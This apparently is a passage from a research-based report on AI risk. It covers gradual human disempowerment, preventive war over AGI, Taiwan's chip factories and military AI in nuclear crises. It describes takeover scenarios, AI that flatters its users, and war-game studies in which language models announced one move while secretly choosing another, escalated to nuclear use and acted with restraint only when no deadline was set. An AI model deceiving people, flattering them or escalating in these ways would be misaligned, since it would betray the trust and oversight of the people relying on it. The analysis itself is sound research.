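People might also prefer not to hear the truth. In Davidson's attempt to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, customers choose AI that flatters them, governments choose AI that justifies their policies, and companies stop selling systems that give unwelcome warnings. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that even a system that can only give advice may gain control as its user stops questioning it. A safety test of individual answers would miss this because the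 user's trust grows after the test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice a gradual loss of control until they have given up their authority.

Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected but still thought the danger fairly small. Companies need accurate advice for their own decisions, and training AI to be truthful where people can check its answers may make it truthful elsewhere. Reliable AI would probably prevent disasters caused by ignorance, but it would help less where everyone understands the danger and nobody trusts the others to stop.

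### Could owners and voters take back control?

If AI did all the work, people would earn no wages, but some would still own the companies and the machines. Davidson points out that the owners' AI systems could invest for them, and that governments could tax any income AI systems earned for themselves. Most people might lose their economic power while a minority kept a great deal of it.

Jan Kulveit, replying to Davidson, argues that ownership and taxation are only as secure as the state that enforces them. An institution may also collect money in someone's name without giving that person any say over it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs in the 13th century, when the king had real influence over taxes and could spend the money.

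Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and a revolution drove out James II. Later British monarchs gave way partly because they knew what might happen if they refused. By analogy, AI systems might have to take some countries by force before others surrendered peacefully, which would look much more like a conventional AI takeover.

Jedlička also expects people to resist, and says that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the problem but none that corrects it. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to demand limits on the use of AI.

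The writers had leverage because the studios needed them. People whom AI had already replaced would have much less. Once a gradual problem has begun, people may therefore have less power to do anything about it, which complicates Davidson's suggestion that society can wait because the problem will be easier to understand by then.

### What would make the loss permanent?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, say that handing over decisions to AI becomes an existential catastrophe only if people permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's future and have no realistic way to regain it. A government that has let AI run its tax system for thirty years could still train new officials, provided it kept the authority to replace the system and had time to do so.

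Several things could make recovery unrealistic. If AI systems ran the farms and power stations and nobody else knew how, switching off the AI could cause a famine. In the last version of Critch's story, governments cannot close the production web without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Soldiers who refused to obey have brought down many regimes, and automated police and armies would remove that check. International rivalry could also prevent recovery, because the first country to take back control would fall behind the rest. Countries would then need the cooperation they had failed to achieve earlier, with less power to enforce it.

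People could live through this outcome without seeing it as a disaster. In Davidson's version, they live comfortably while AI systems use more than 99% of the world's resources for things that no human values. Because nobody expects to die, nobody has a strong personal reason to stop it. The outcome would still be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

Davidson, however, thinks a loss of human control need not be bad. He argues that because people are often selfish and incompetent, refusing to hand power to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki count a permanent loss of human influence as existential even if people survive and prosper. The disagreement is partly about whether human control matters for its own sake or only for its results.

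Davidson considers it more likely that a few people will keep control than that everyone will lose it. Rulers who no longer needed anyone else's work or obedience would be very hard to remove. If they governed the whole world, or if every state came to have such rulers, the result could be a permanent tyranny that arose without a war and with AI systems that followed instructions.

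## Could the prospect of advanced AI start a war between great powers?

A government that expected a rival to build superintelligence might start a preventive war to stop it. Such a war would do enormous damage to both sides, so both would have reason to make a deal instead. Political scientists have a theory of why such deals fail, which helps show what would make a war over AI more or less likely.

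### Why costly wars happen

The political scientist James Fearon contributed the most to this theory. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two states bargaining over $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each side (half of $100, less $20). Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30, such as $50 each or $65 and $35.

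Such deals also exist when one side is stronger. Suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A and B the fractions a and b of what they are disputing. Both then prefer peace on any terms that give A a share between

p − a and p + b.

The distance between these limits is a + b, the total cost of the war. A more destructive war therefore leaves more deals that both sides would prefer to fighting, and nuclear powers should have a great many.

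Some prizes are hard to divide, but Fearon doubts that this is often the real obstacle, because states can pay each other or link one dispute to another. He blames most of the failures on two other problems. One is that states have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about it. If both states in the $100 example are sure they would win, each expects $80 from a war, and no split gives both that much. Talking may not help, since a weak state would also say it was strong. In 1904 many Russians dismissed Japan's armed forces. Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, but Russia would have had no reason to believe boasts about their army, and revealing their war plans would have made winning harder.

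AI could make this problem worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments could easily disagree about who is ahead. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had broken into its military networks. Like the Japanese in 1904, the rival could not reveal this advantage without the risk of losing it.

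The other problem is that states may be unable to commit to a deal. They can be in a prisoner's dilemma, where both prefer peace to open war but each would most like to attack the other by surprise. With no higher authority to enforce promises, a deal can fail even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

### When a rival is about to become stronger

Preventive war is the most important case. In a simple example, a state is declining relative to its rival, and the two are disputing something worth 1 today and 4 in the future. If the declining state attacks now, it has a 0.5 chance of winning all 5 and loses 0.5 by fighting. War is therefore worth 2 to it (0.5 × 5 − 0.5).

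If the declining state waits, its rival will become so strong that the state would have only a 0.1 chance of winning a war. Fighting then over the remaining 4 would cost it 0.4, leaving an expected gain of zero (0.1 × 4 − 0.4), so the rival will have no reason to offer it anything. The most the state can get by waiting is all of today's 1. It attacks because that is less than the 2 it expects from attacking now.

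A better deal does exist. An even split would give each side 2.5, and war is worth only 2 to either of them. But only 1 is available today, so the rival would have to pay the other 1.5 later, when nobody could make it pay. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts of power are what make such promises worthless. Changing the example shows why size, speed and certainty matter:

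| What the declining state expects | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Its chance of winning will fall to 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| There is a 25% chance of that fall | 2 | 2.2 |
| Its chance of winning will fall only to 0.4 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Its chance will fall to 0.1, but war costs 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the balance of power has a 75% chance of staying the same. If it does, the declining state can still expect 1.6 in the future (0.5 × 4 − 0.4), so waiting is worth up to 2.2 (1 + 0.75 × 1.6), and peace holds. With these numbers, the state attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than 37.5% likely. The last row is closest to the position of nuclear powers, which could lose more in a war than they could possibly win.

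Fearon emphasises that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, and that it need not fear a later attack. A government that was certain its rival would never invade could therefore still go to war over AI, because it expected the rival to dictate the terms of trade, settle border disputes as it liked and perhaps decide who governed.

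Openness would not necessarily prevent war. If states fight because they lack information about each other, war should become less likely as they learn more. But Powell notes that Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler, because it became more confident that he was an enemy it was unwilling to satisfy. Similarly, inspecting a rival's AI project could calm a government that had overestimated the project, or it could confirm a government's worst fears.

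Building powerful AI is also a choice, whereas the state in the example becomes stronger whatever it does. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro on shifts of power that come from deliberate military programmes, such as a project to build nuclear weapons. A state may decide against such a programme if it expects that starting one would provoke an attack. In their account, war becomes likely when the other side can't tell whether a programme exists. AI programmes are only partly observable, since satellites can detect a large data centre but not how capable the systems inside it are.

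### Would a state attack to stop a rival's AGI?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, applies this kind of reasoning to AGI. It considers three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. The newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables in the analysis: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive action would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

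The power shift would have to be large, fast and lasting to justify a war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that it will be. He expects progress to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with years of testing and manufacturing between a discovery and its use. No government would then face a single moment when it had to act or submit. Rendall and colleagues take more seriously the possibility that AI systems will rapidly improve their successors and give one state a decisive advantage before others can adapt. Nobody knows which is right, but the uncertainty is a reason to wait if leaders think a sudden shift is fairly unlikely.

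An effective strike would also be difficult to carry out. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence on the other side's progress would be too unreliable for either government to know when to strike. A government that was behind might prefer to steal its rival's models. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content for the Americans to reach AGI first if they expected China to put it to better use. Bombing American laboratories would then destroy the research they hoped to copy.

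A country that attacks a nuclear power could be destroyed in return. Leaders might accept that risk if they thought war was coming anyway and that waiting would leave them in a weaker position to fight it. But the rivalry between the United States and China could end. Mueller finds it odd that people who predict extraordinary technological change often assume that this hostility will stay the same.

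A preventive attack therefore makes sense only if a government reaches pessimistic conclusions on several questions at once. Burdette and Demelash consider an attack relatively more likely if its purpose is to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it is to prevent one. A state without AGI has more to fear, but a state that already has it may be able to attack more effectively and with fewer losses. The state with AGI also knows what it would lose if a rival caught up, while a state that is behind has to act on a guess about a technology that does not exist yet.

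The closest historical test is America's nuclear monopoly, and the outcome is encouraging. The forum post *AI and the Probability of Conflict* notes that John von Neumann and Bertrand Russell favoured a strike on the Soviet Union while it was developing its own bomb, though Russell's position was closer to an ultimatum. American leaders decided against a strike because the consequences would be too severe, even though they had no nuclear retaliation to fear. A state with a monopoly on AGI would risk such retaliation if it attacked a nuclear-armed rival, unless it thought its AI could destroy the rival's weapons first. Still, this is one case, and other American leaders might have chosen differently.

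### What leaders believe

In his chapter, Mueller argues that stability depends more on leaders' beliefs and expectations about AGI than on what it can do. He compares a Chinese leadership that expects a decisive defeat in AI to the Japanese leaders of 1941, who started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation.

Fearon, in the same collection, is much less worried about AGI itself. He expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting well-prepared states from conquest, even by a rival with AGI, so the rival could not dictate terms on the issues those states care about most. If he is right, AGI would shift power less than many people fear, which weakens the rational case for preventive war, though this will keep the peace only if governments agree with him.

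*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports some evidence that beliefs about AGI matter, drawn from exercises on how the American government should respond to it. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal processes. The participants were responding to the same scenario, so their disagreement came at least partly from their ideas about AGI. But an exercise carries none of the risks of a real decision, and "aggressive" need not mean a military attack.

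Leaders may also believe that an opposing government is behind a private company's work. AlphaGo, a Go-playing system from Google DeepMind, defeated some of the world's best players in 2016 and 2017. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research which found that Chinese military researchers, in their responses to these wins, consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power.

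Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are at the alarmed end of the debate. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance and want to use that threat as a deterrent. They warn that destabilising advances in AI could raise the odds of great-power conflict. Patell and Guest place them at the opposite extreme from Burdette and colleagues on the likelihood of preventive war. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, fears that a state may feel it must strike first if it thinks its nuclear deterrent is about to become useless.

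The two sides disagree less than they appear to. According to the RAND analysis quoted by Import AI, the odds of attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these to come quickly and last. Much the same beliefs lead Hendrycks and colleagues to expect sabotage. The low estimate is therefore partly a judgement that leaders will not come to hold such beliefs, or will find attacking too dangerous even if they do.

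For now, few American or Chinese officials seem to expect AI to bring about their country's defeat. Mazarr says that American officials assume they can stay ahead, and that most reports on Chinese official thinking find no sense of an approaching defeat. But these beliefs could change within a few months if AI led to a dramatic advance in weapons or hacking. Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power may make an attack more likely, but keeping quiet would leave leaders less prepared for the technology's other dangers. Mueller advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, but admits that companies have a strong incentive to do so to attract investment.

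### Small attacks that grow

A preventive attack could be much smaller than a missile barrage, such as hacking a company's training systems, sabotaging its power supply or assassinating researchers. Data centres are already targets in ordinary wars. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

Mueller thinks large wars between great powers are the easiest to deter, because everyone can see how much damage they would do. A cyberattack looks less damaging and may be hard to trace, which weakens the threat of retaliation. In the worked example, suppose the declining state can launch a cyberattack that lowers its payoff by 0.3 and has an even chance of preventing the shift. Attacking is then worth 1.5 (1 − 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.6), compared with 1 for waiting. If the cyberattack also had a 5% chance of leading to a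 nuclear war that the state valued at −10, attacking would be worth about 0.9, and waiting would again be better.

A leader would attack if they put the chance of escalation at 1% but not at 5%, and nobody can estimate such a risk that precisely. A great-power war over AI therefore seems more likely to begin with a limited attack by a leader who underestimates the response than with a deliberate decision to fight a world war.

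### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan complicates the view that a war over AI is unlikely. Its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that train leading American AI systems. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, and the United States might defend it.

These factories are less protected than AI development inside the United States. The most important ones are few and close to China, and an attack on them would be less likely to bring nuclear retaliation than an attack on data centres in Virginia. Because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, American developers might also lose more than Chinese ones if Taiwan's output stopped.

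Destroying Taiwan's chip factories would still be a poor way to stop an American AGI project. The chips already in American data centres would keep working, so the attack would come too late if AGI were only months away. If AGI were ten years away, American companies would have time to build factories elsewhere. The attack would make most sense if Chinese leaders expected AGI in a few years and thought those years would be decisive. Even then, China would lose the Taiwanese chips its industry buys and would risk war with the United States.

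The larger danger may be that AI makes the existing dispute over Taiwan harder to settle. Powell describes a commitment problem that arises when states bargain over something that affects their future strength. His examples include the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Giving way makes the other side stronger and so able to demand more. If advanced chips determine who leads in AI, bargaining over Taiwan raises the same problem. Nationalism makes the island even harder to divide, as Fearon observes of modern territorial disputes in general. The United States has also long avoided saying whether it would fight for Taiwan, so China has to guess.

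AI could also give China a reason to act against Taiwan soon, even if its leaders did not care about the chips. If they expected American AI to put the island permanently out of reach, they would be in the position of the declining state. AI could instead shift the military balance in China's favour. Fearon's 2025 chapter considers whether AGI could help China find and disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He thinks better targeting would probably favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves to take territory. An army crossing about 130 kilometres of sea to reach Taiwan would be very exposed.

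War over Taiwan could also break out for reasons unrelated to AI, and Mueller points out that either power might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken it. Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is therefore more convincing for a sudden attack on a rival's laboratories than for a war over Taiwan, where AI only has to make an existing risk somewhat worse.

### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

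Some researchers want to reduce the danger of war without slowing AI down. Mueller describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack: make it unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive. Patell and Guest concentrate on the last. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. They call this restraint and argue that it would be in America's interest, since a preventive war would be very damaging even for the winner.

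A simple promise would run into the commitment problem. States usually make promises believable by creating a penalty for breaking them. For example, a president might make a public pledge and expect to lose the trust of voters and allies by going back on it. Patell and Guest identify two reasons why such penalties may not be enough.

They call one the power-shift problem. A penalty that would deter a country today might not deter it once it has a decisive strategic advantage. If a government agrees to forfeit a trillion dollars for breaking its word, that is a serious commitment now, but perhaps not after AI has made its economy a hundred times larger. An aggressive government could pretend to be restrained, wait until it had the advantage and then break its promise. Its voters might not mind if they benefited, and other countries might no longer be able to punish it.

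The other is the type-shift problem. Even a sincere promise may not last, because the people who made it will leave office or change their minds, and having enormous power might alter what they want. A Chinese official could believe everything the current US president says and still worry about the next one.

The United States could try to make it impossible to break its promises, through what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. They also discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern how AI systems behave, using hardware to keep AI from having certain capabilities, and changing who decides how the government uses its systems. Some of their other ideas depend on technology that does not exist. They concede that measures like these would probably not completely reassure a rival that is sure the United States both will gain a decisive advantage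 and wants to use it against them.

There is more hope for promises of restraint if the rival is uncertain, because a promise could then prevent a war without being fully believed. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States will get it if it is, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it to subjugate China. Multiplying these gives a 51% chance of subjugation, which is above the 37.5% at which the declining state attacks in the worked example. If a promise of restraint reduced only the last figure to 50%, the total would fall to 32% and China would wait.

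The numbers are invented, and a leader who feared national extinction might attack at a much lower probability. But restraint would have to work only until the danger passed. Patell and Guest point out that a rival might expect an American lead to be temporary, in which case it would need reassurance for only a few years. Giving up an advantage in this way has some precedent, since at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a nuclear war.

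Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for this to be enough, but thinks it could be a basis for further measures.

### Surviving a rival's lead

A state that could withstand whatever its rival did with AGI would have less reason to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to do so by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AGI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it. It is modeled on the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable after they took steps to make their forces harder to destroy.

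The plan's backup data centres and better cyberdefence would make an attack on American AI less likely to succeed. Its defences against AI-enabled weapons would also make a Chinese lead less frightening to Americans, because they would lose less power if China reached AGI first. In the worked example, the declining state attacks if its chance of winning would fall to 0.1, but waits if it would fall only to 0.4. Good defences could keep the fall small enough that the state waits.

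Resilience is more dependable than a promise because it does not require trust. But China would need defences of its own, and American preparations would do little to reassure it and might even frighten it. If Chinese leaders feared what the United States would do with AGI and saw that American data centres would be invulnerable in three years, they would have a reason to attack before then. Restraint and resilience therefore work better together, although Mueller warns that they can conflict. For example, a country cannot make its AI industry as safe as possible from attack while deliberately leaving it vulnerable to reassure its rival.

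The defences would also have to keep up with the weapons, possibly for decades and at great expense. Powell shows that this expense can itself cause war. A state may prefer to fight if it expects that deterring its enemy forever would be a greater burden than trying to eliminate the threat once. Between nuclear powers, trying to eliminate the threat would usually be far worse than continuing to deter it. Leaders would be more tempted to try if they came to believe that AI could let them do it with few losses.

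## How could military AI turn a crisis into nuclear war?

A war over Taiwan could start with conventional weapons and turn nuclear. In his 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon compares a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. A country losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk of nuclear war, or use a few nuclear weapons, hoping that its enemy cares less about the dispute and will give way. The bidding could end in a full nuclear exchange even if neither side wanted one. AI could speed up the bidding and give each side false beliefs about the other.

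Public debate about military AI has focused more on autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a human operator, than on nuclear weapons. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, a 2023 book chapter by Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, considers nuclear weapons the greater danger. Maas and colleagues doubt that drone swarms could soon kill a million people across several regions, their threshold for a global catastrophe. One reason was the limited supply of drones. An earlier version of the chapter cites a 2019 estimate that buyers worldwide would purchase only about 2,000 military attack drones over the following decade. That reason has weakened, since Ukraine alone has since made millions of small drones a year. But even a swarm as deadly as the Hiroshima bomb would do far less damage than a large nuclear arsenal.

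### Six routes to escalation

Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could make nuclear escalation more likely. These centre on nuclear command, control and communications: the warning radars and satellites, the links between leaders and launch crews, and the people who operate them. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, calls putting AI into these systems the most serious long-term risk.

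Military AI could most directly turn a crisis into nuclear war if a state let it order a launch, or choose the targets, without human supervision. Such a system could act on a false alarm that a person would have doubted. The Soviet Union came close to automating launches late in the Cold War with Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which officers could switch on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the Soviet arsenal almost automatically, with only a few human operators still involved. Some American commentators have called for an AI version, but senior defence officials have rejected the idea, and few states seem interested in automating launch decisions.

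AI could also leave people in charge but give them less time to decide. If commanders believe that an enemy's AI can plan and order a strike within minutes, they may think they have to respond just as fast. They could then rush their decision even if the enemy has no such system.

Another danger comes from AI in ordinary systems that nuclear forces depend on, such as power grids. Suppose an AI managing a grid mistakenly cuts power to a warning radar during a crisis. Officers might not know whether the radar went dark because of a power cut or because an attack had begun.

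False information could have a similar effect. A terrorist group might release a convincing forgery of a president ordering a nuclear alert, hoping to make two rivals fight. Strategists call this catalytic escalation, because a third party sets off a war between two others.

AI also makes cyberattacks more powerful, including attacks on nuclear command systems that contain no AI. The attacker may not intend to threaten nuclear forces. Some Chinese missile systems can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so Beijing could interpret an attempt to disrupt its conventional missiles as an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

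Finally, AI could upset the balance between nuclear forces. Cheap autonomous drones might track submarines that were previously safe. A state might send the drones only to keep watch, but its rival could conclude they were there to prepare a first strike.

The chapter does not estimate how likely any of these possibilities is, but they do show that a ban on automated launch would achieve little by itself. A president could keep sole authority over nuclear weapons and still make a disastrous decision because of a forged recording, a failed radar or fear for the country's submarines.

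### Could AI make a disarming strike possible?

Countries protect their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, by hiding submarines in the ocean and moving missile launchers around by road. AI might threaten this capability by combining data from satellites, underwater sensors and drones to find all these weapons at once. It might also make missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived an attack.

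Fearon argues that neither is likely, even with superintelligence. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the operation against the real target. Air traffic operators learn from running their system every day, but a government planning a disarming strike would have only simulations, and it could not tell whether AI had made them more accurate or merely more convincing.

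Destroying all of a country's submarines and mobile launchers is hard even if each strike is very likely to succeed. If there are 110 of them and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the probability of destroying them all is only 33%. Failures would probably not be independent, since one mistaken assumption about sonar could leave every submarine afloat. That correlation would improve the odds of complete success, but it would also make a failure much worse for the attacker.

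Missile defence would help the attacker, though perhaps not enough. If ten missiles survived the strike and the defence had a 90% chance of stopping each one, it would have a 35% chance of stopping all ten, so the attacker would probably lose at least one city.

The defender can also make the task harder by deploying decoys and by choosing patrol routes at random, so that even a superintelligence could not predict them. It can deliver weapons in ways that missile defence would not stop. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. A frightened state could even smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's cities in advance. Fearon points out that smugglers bring in huge quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

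An attacker might try to disable the command network instead. Fearon replies that a country can disconnect the network from outside systems. He adds that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but doubts nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

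His argument is convincing for countries with large and varied arsenals. It is less reassuring for Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all on submarines. One breakthrough in finding submarines could put its whole deterrent at risk. Some of the countermeasures are also dangerous. A missile that takes no instructions after launch is safe from hackers, but nobody can call it back. Nuclear weapons hidden in foreign cities might deter an attack, but thieves could find them, or one could go off by accident.

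### When each side fears the other will strike first

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never made a disarming strike possible. Suppose a leader in a crisis counts being struck first as a loss of 100. Striking first is a loss of 95, because the enemy would keep most of its weapons and retaliate. If the leader waits and no attack comes, the leader loses nothing. The leader would therefore strike first only if an enemy attack seemed more than 95% likely.

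Now suppose AI finds some of the enemy's launchers, so that striking first would mean a loss of 60. This would still be a national disaster, but the leader would now strike if an enemy attack seemed more than 60% likely. The enemy's leader can make the same calculation. Each leader therefore has more reason to expect an attack, which makes striking first more attractive.

Fearon accepts that this could happen. He thinks a planned first strike in peacetime is unlikely, but sees more danger in each side's fear of the other during an intense crisis or the early days of a war. He proposes making nuclear forces harder to destroy. That would work if states had time, but building submarines or new launchers takes years, and a crisis might come first.

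As with preventive war, leaders' beliefs could matter more than the technology. A government that trusted Fearon's analysis would have little reason to panic. But intelligence officers who saw a rival's drones following their submarines might not be reassured by it, and they would have to advise their leaders before they knew what the drones could do.

### Language models as wartime leaders

Researchers have also studied how AI systems behave when they make the decisions themselves, by having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play leaders in simulated crises. In a 2024 study of war games between invented countries, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and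 China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers in a longer game, played 21 times for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and told only that model.

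Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. The table shows how often it reached each level of escalation:

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts, threats or demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
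| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, and strategic ones for targets such as an enemy's cities. The game ranks threatening a strategic attack above using tactical weapons, so the second row may include cases in which a model made a threat but did not use a nuclear weapon.

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice (last row) without choosing it. It chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and a simulated accident turned each into all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. One of GPT-5.2's accidents happened in the same scenario.

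The game offered eight ways to concede, from a minor concession to complete surrender, but no model ever used any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The models differed most in how they handled deadlines. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its appearances and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight. Opponents had often concluded from GPT-5.2's earlier restraint that it would not attack. A safety test without a deadline could have led human observers to the same conclusion.

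Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the change. Deadlines also make the game less realistic, because a model can win by launching a nuclear attack on the last turn without facing the consequences that a real leader would, such as having to govern a country afterwards.

### Asking the same question five times

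*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In each escalation scenario, the model reads about a crisis and recommends whether a particular country should avoid escalating, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. Each model answered every version of every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers in all.

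The share of escalation answers that recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Recommendations of actual nuclear use were rare, at less than 2% for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often (1.9%), although it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use.

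The nuclear share also varied with the acting country, averaging 31% across the models for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the nuclear share for three models, by up to eight percentage points, and did not significantly lower it for any.

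The models often changed their answers when asked the same question again, which is the most worrying result for anyone seeking their advice. All five of a model's answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear option at least once. For the Chinese model DeepSeek, this figure was 42%. A planner who asked only once could therefore be advised to make a nuclear threat that the same model would not recommend if asked again.

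Consistency does not guarantee restraint. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often. Caution in one area also does not necessarily carry over to another, since Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but was more reluctant than most to cooperate on arms control.

The models appear much less prone to escalate in this benchmark than in Payne's study. GPT-5.2 took part in both, and it reached the tactical nuclear level in all of its deadline games but recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its benchmark answers. Part of the difference is that a game gives a player many chances to use nuclear weapons. A player with a 2% chance of using them on each turn would do so at least once in more than a quarter of 16-turn games. Payne's scoring, which ranks strategic threats above tactical use, may explain some of the rest. But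 his game also gave the models an opponent to beat, a history of broken promises and sometimes a deadline, all of which the benchmark leaves out.

Neither study can show how likely a real nuclear war is. Neither tested people on the same task, so we cannot tell whether human advisers would have been calmer or more consistent. A military would give its AI instructions, documents and tools that could change its behaviour, and a model's recommendation matters only if somebody follows it. Payne suggests that the models may lack the horror of nuclear war that has helped restrain human leaders. He also suggests that human restraint may look stronger than it is, because no crisis since 1945 has tested it hard enough.

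The studies are better evidence about how to test military AI. A model that seems restrained in one setting may escalate in another, and a model that answers sensibly once may answer differently when asked again. Any military that uses such models for planning should therefore test the exact system it intends to use, repeatedly and under pressure.

### Could AI prevent a false alarm?

AI could also make a crisis safer. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early-warning systems could help prevent nuclear escalation if people understand the risks better. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon's chapter, expects AGI to improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states.

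AI might help catch false alarms like the one in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning. AI that compared the satellite images with radar and weather data might have found the error quickly, without relying on one officer's judgement.

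But people might also trust a better system too much. Suppose the old system gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and officers trust it so little that they would act on only one false alarm in 1,000. AI then reduces false alarms to one night in 100,000. If officers now trust the system enough to act on one false alarm in ten, the chance of launching by mistake is the same as before. With these invented numbers, AI makes people safer only if officers become less than 100 times as likely to act on a false alarm.

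Fearon's point about testing applies to warning systems too. Engineers can check whether AI recognises old false alarms, but they have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to test it on. Letting AI give reasons to doubt an alarm would be safer than letting it confirm one, but could still be dangerous if the AI mistook a real attack for a false alarm and an enemy learned how to cause that mistake.

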